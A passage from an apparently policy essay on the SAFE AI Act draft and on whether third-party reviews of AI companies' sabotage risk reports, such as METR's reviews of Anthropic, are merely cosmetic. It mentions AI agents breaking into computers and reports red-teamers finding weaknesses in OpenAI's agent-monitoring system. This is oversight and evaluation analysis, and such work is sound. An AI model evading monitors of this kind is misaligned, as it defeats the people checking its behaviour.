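The SAFE AI Act draft is closer to Shavell's combination. Liability would cover harms that companies can pay for, such as an AI agent breaking into a stranger's computer. To prevent harms they cannot pay for, the government could block dangerous models and limit how fast capabilities grow. Evaluators inside the companies would also give the regulator some of the knowledge it lacks, though they might still depend on employees to explain what they see. The draft would not necessarily let the public see more than it does now.

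Timing is another weakness. Most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it in December 2026, they would begin in mid-2028. The AI Futures Project thinks AI will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. If that forecast is roughly right, the evaluators would start work after the period they most need to observe.

### Are these reviews only cosmetic?

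Critics have good reason to suspect cosmetic compliance, because the company usually chooses the reviewer, supplies most of the evidence and has some control over what the reviewer can publish. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was an early trial of this review process, and METR acknowledged at the time that its practices would not withstand a developer who tried to game them.

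The conclusions also seem hard to change. METR found the February argument inadequate, but the rating did not change. By August, the company had found the gap in its filters and become less confident about automated research, but none of its ratings rose above "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section on changes to its threshold for automated AI research. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold, but if its models are approaching the old threshold when it does, a reviewer should assess the models against both.

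Reviews can also come too late to affect a decision. METR published its verdict on the July models in November, almost four months after the date the assessment covered. By then Anthropic was using newer models to do research.

A purely cosmetic review would not have called the company's analysis weak or disclosed that it had redacted most of the best evidence. METR expected Anthropic to revise the February report in response to its criticism, and METR's access grew from reading documents to spending weeks inside the company. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was skeptical of such reports at first but changed his mind because Anthropic had revealed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it didn't have to disclose. The filter gap shows that preparing a report can reveal problems even if the final rating hardly changes.

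Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the November assessment and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Five days after METR published the assessment, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. Three months earlier, its position had been "not yet." Anthropic said it was relying on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones, so METR's findings may not have been the reason for the change.

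These replies show that the reviews have been more than cosmetic at one company that chose to cooperate, but reviews might still be cosmetic at a company that only wanted to appear scrutinized. Regulators can reduce that danger by choosing the reviewers themselves and giving them a right to see evidence, which would also make it easier for reviewers to criticize a company without losing access.

They can also test safeguards directly instead of reading about them. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and the safety organization Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI used to monitor its AI agents, and found several. A company can write a persuasive description of a monitor that doesn't work, but a successful attempt to evade the monitor is harder to dispute. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected systems in use. METR has not verified this, so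 the next step is to let the testers try again.

Reviewers also need to be tested. A regulator could insert ten serious errors into a draft risk report, such as a miscounted survey answer or a safeguard that covers only some users, and ask a review team to examine it. A team that finds only four is probably missing many similar errors in real reports. The regulator would have the result within weeks and could use it to decide which reviewers to send into AI companies.
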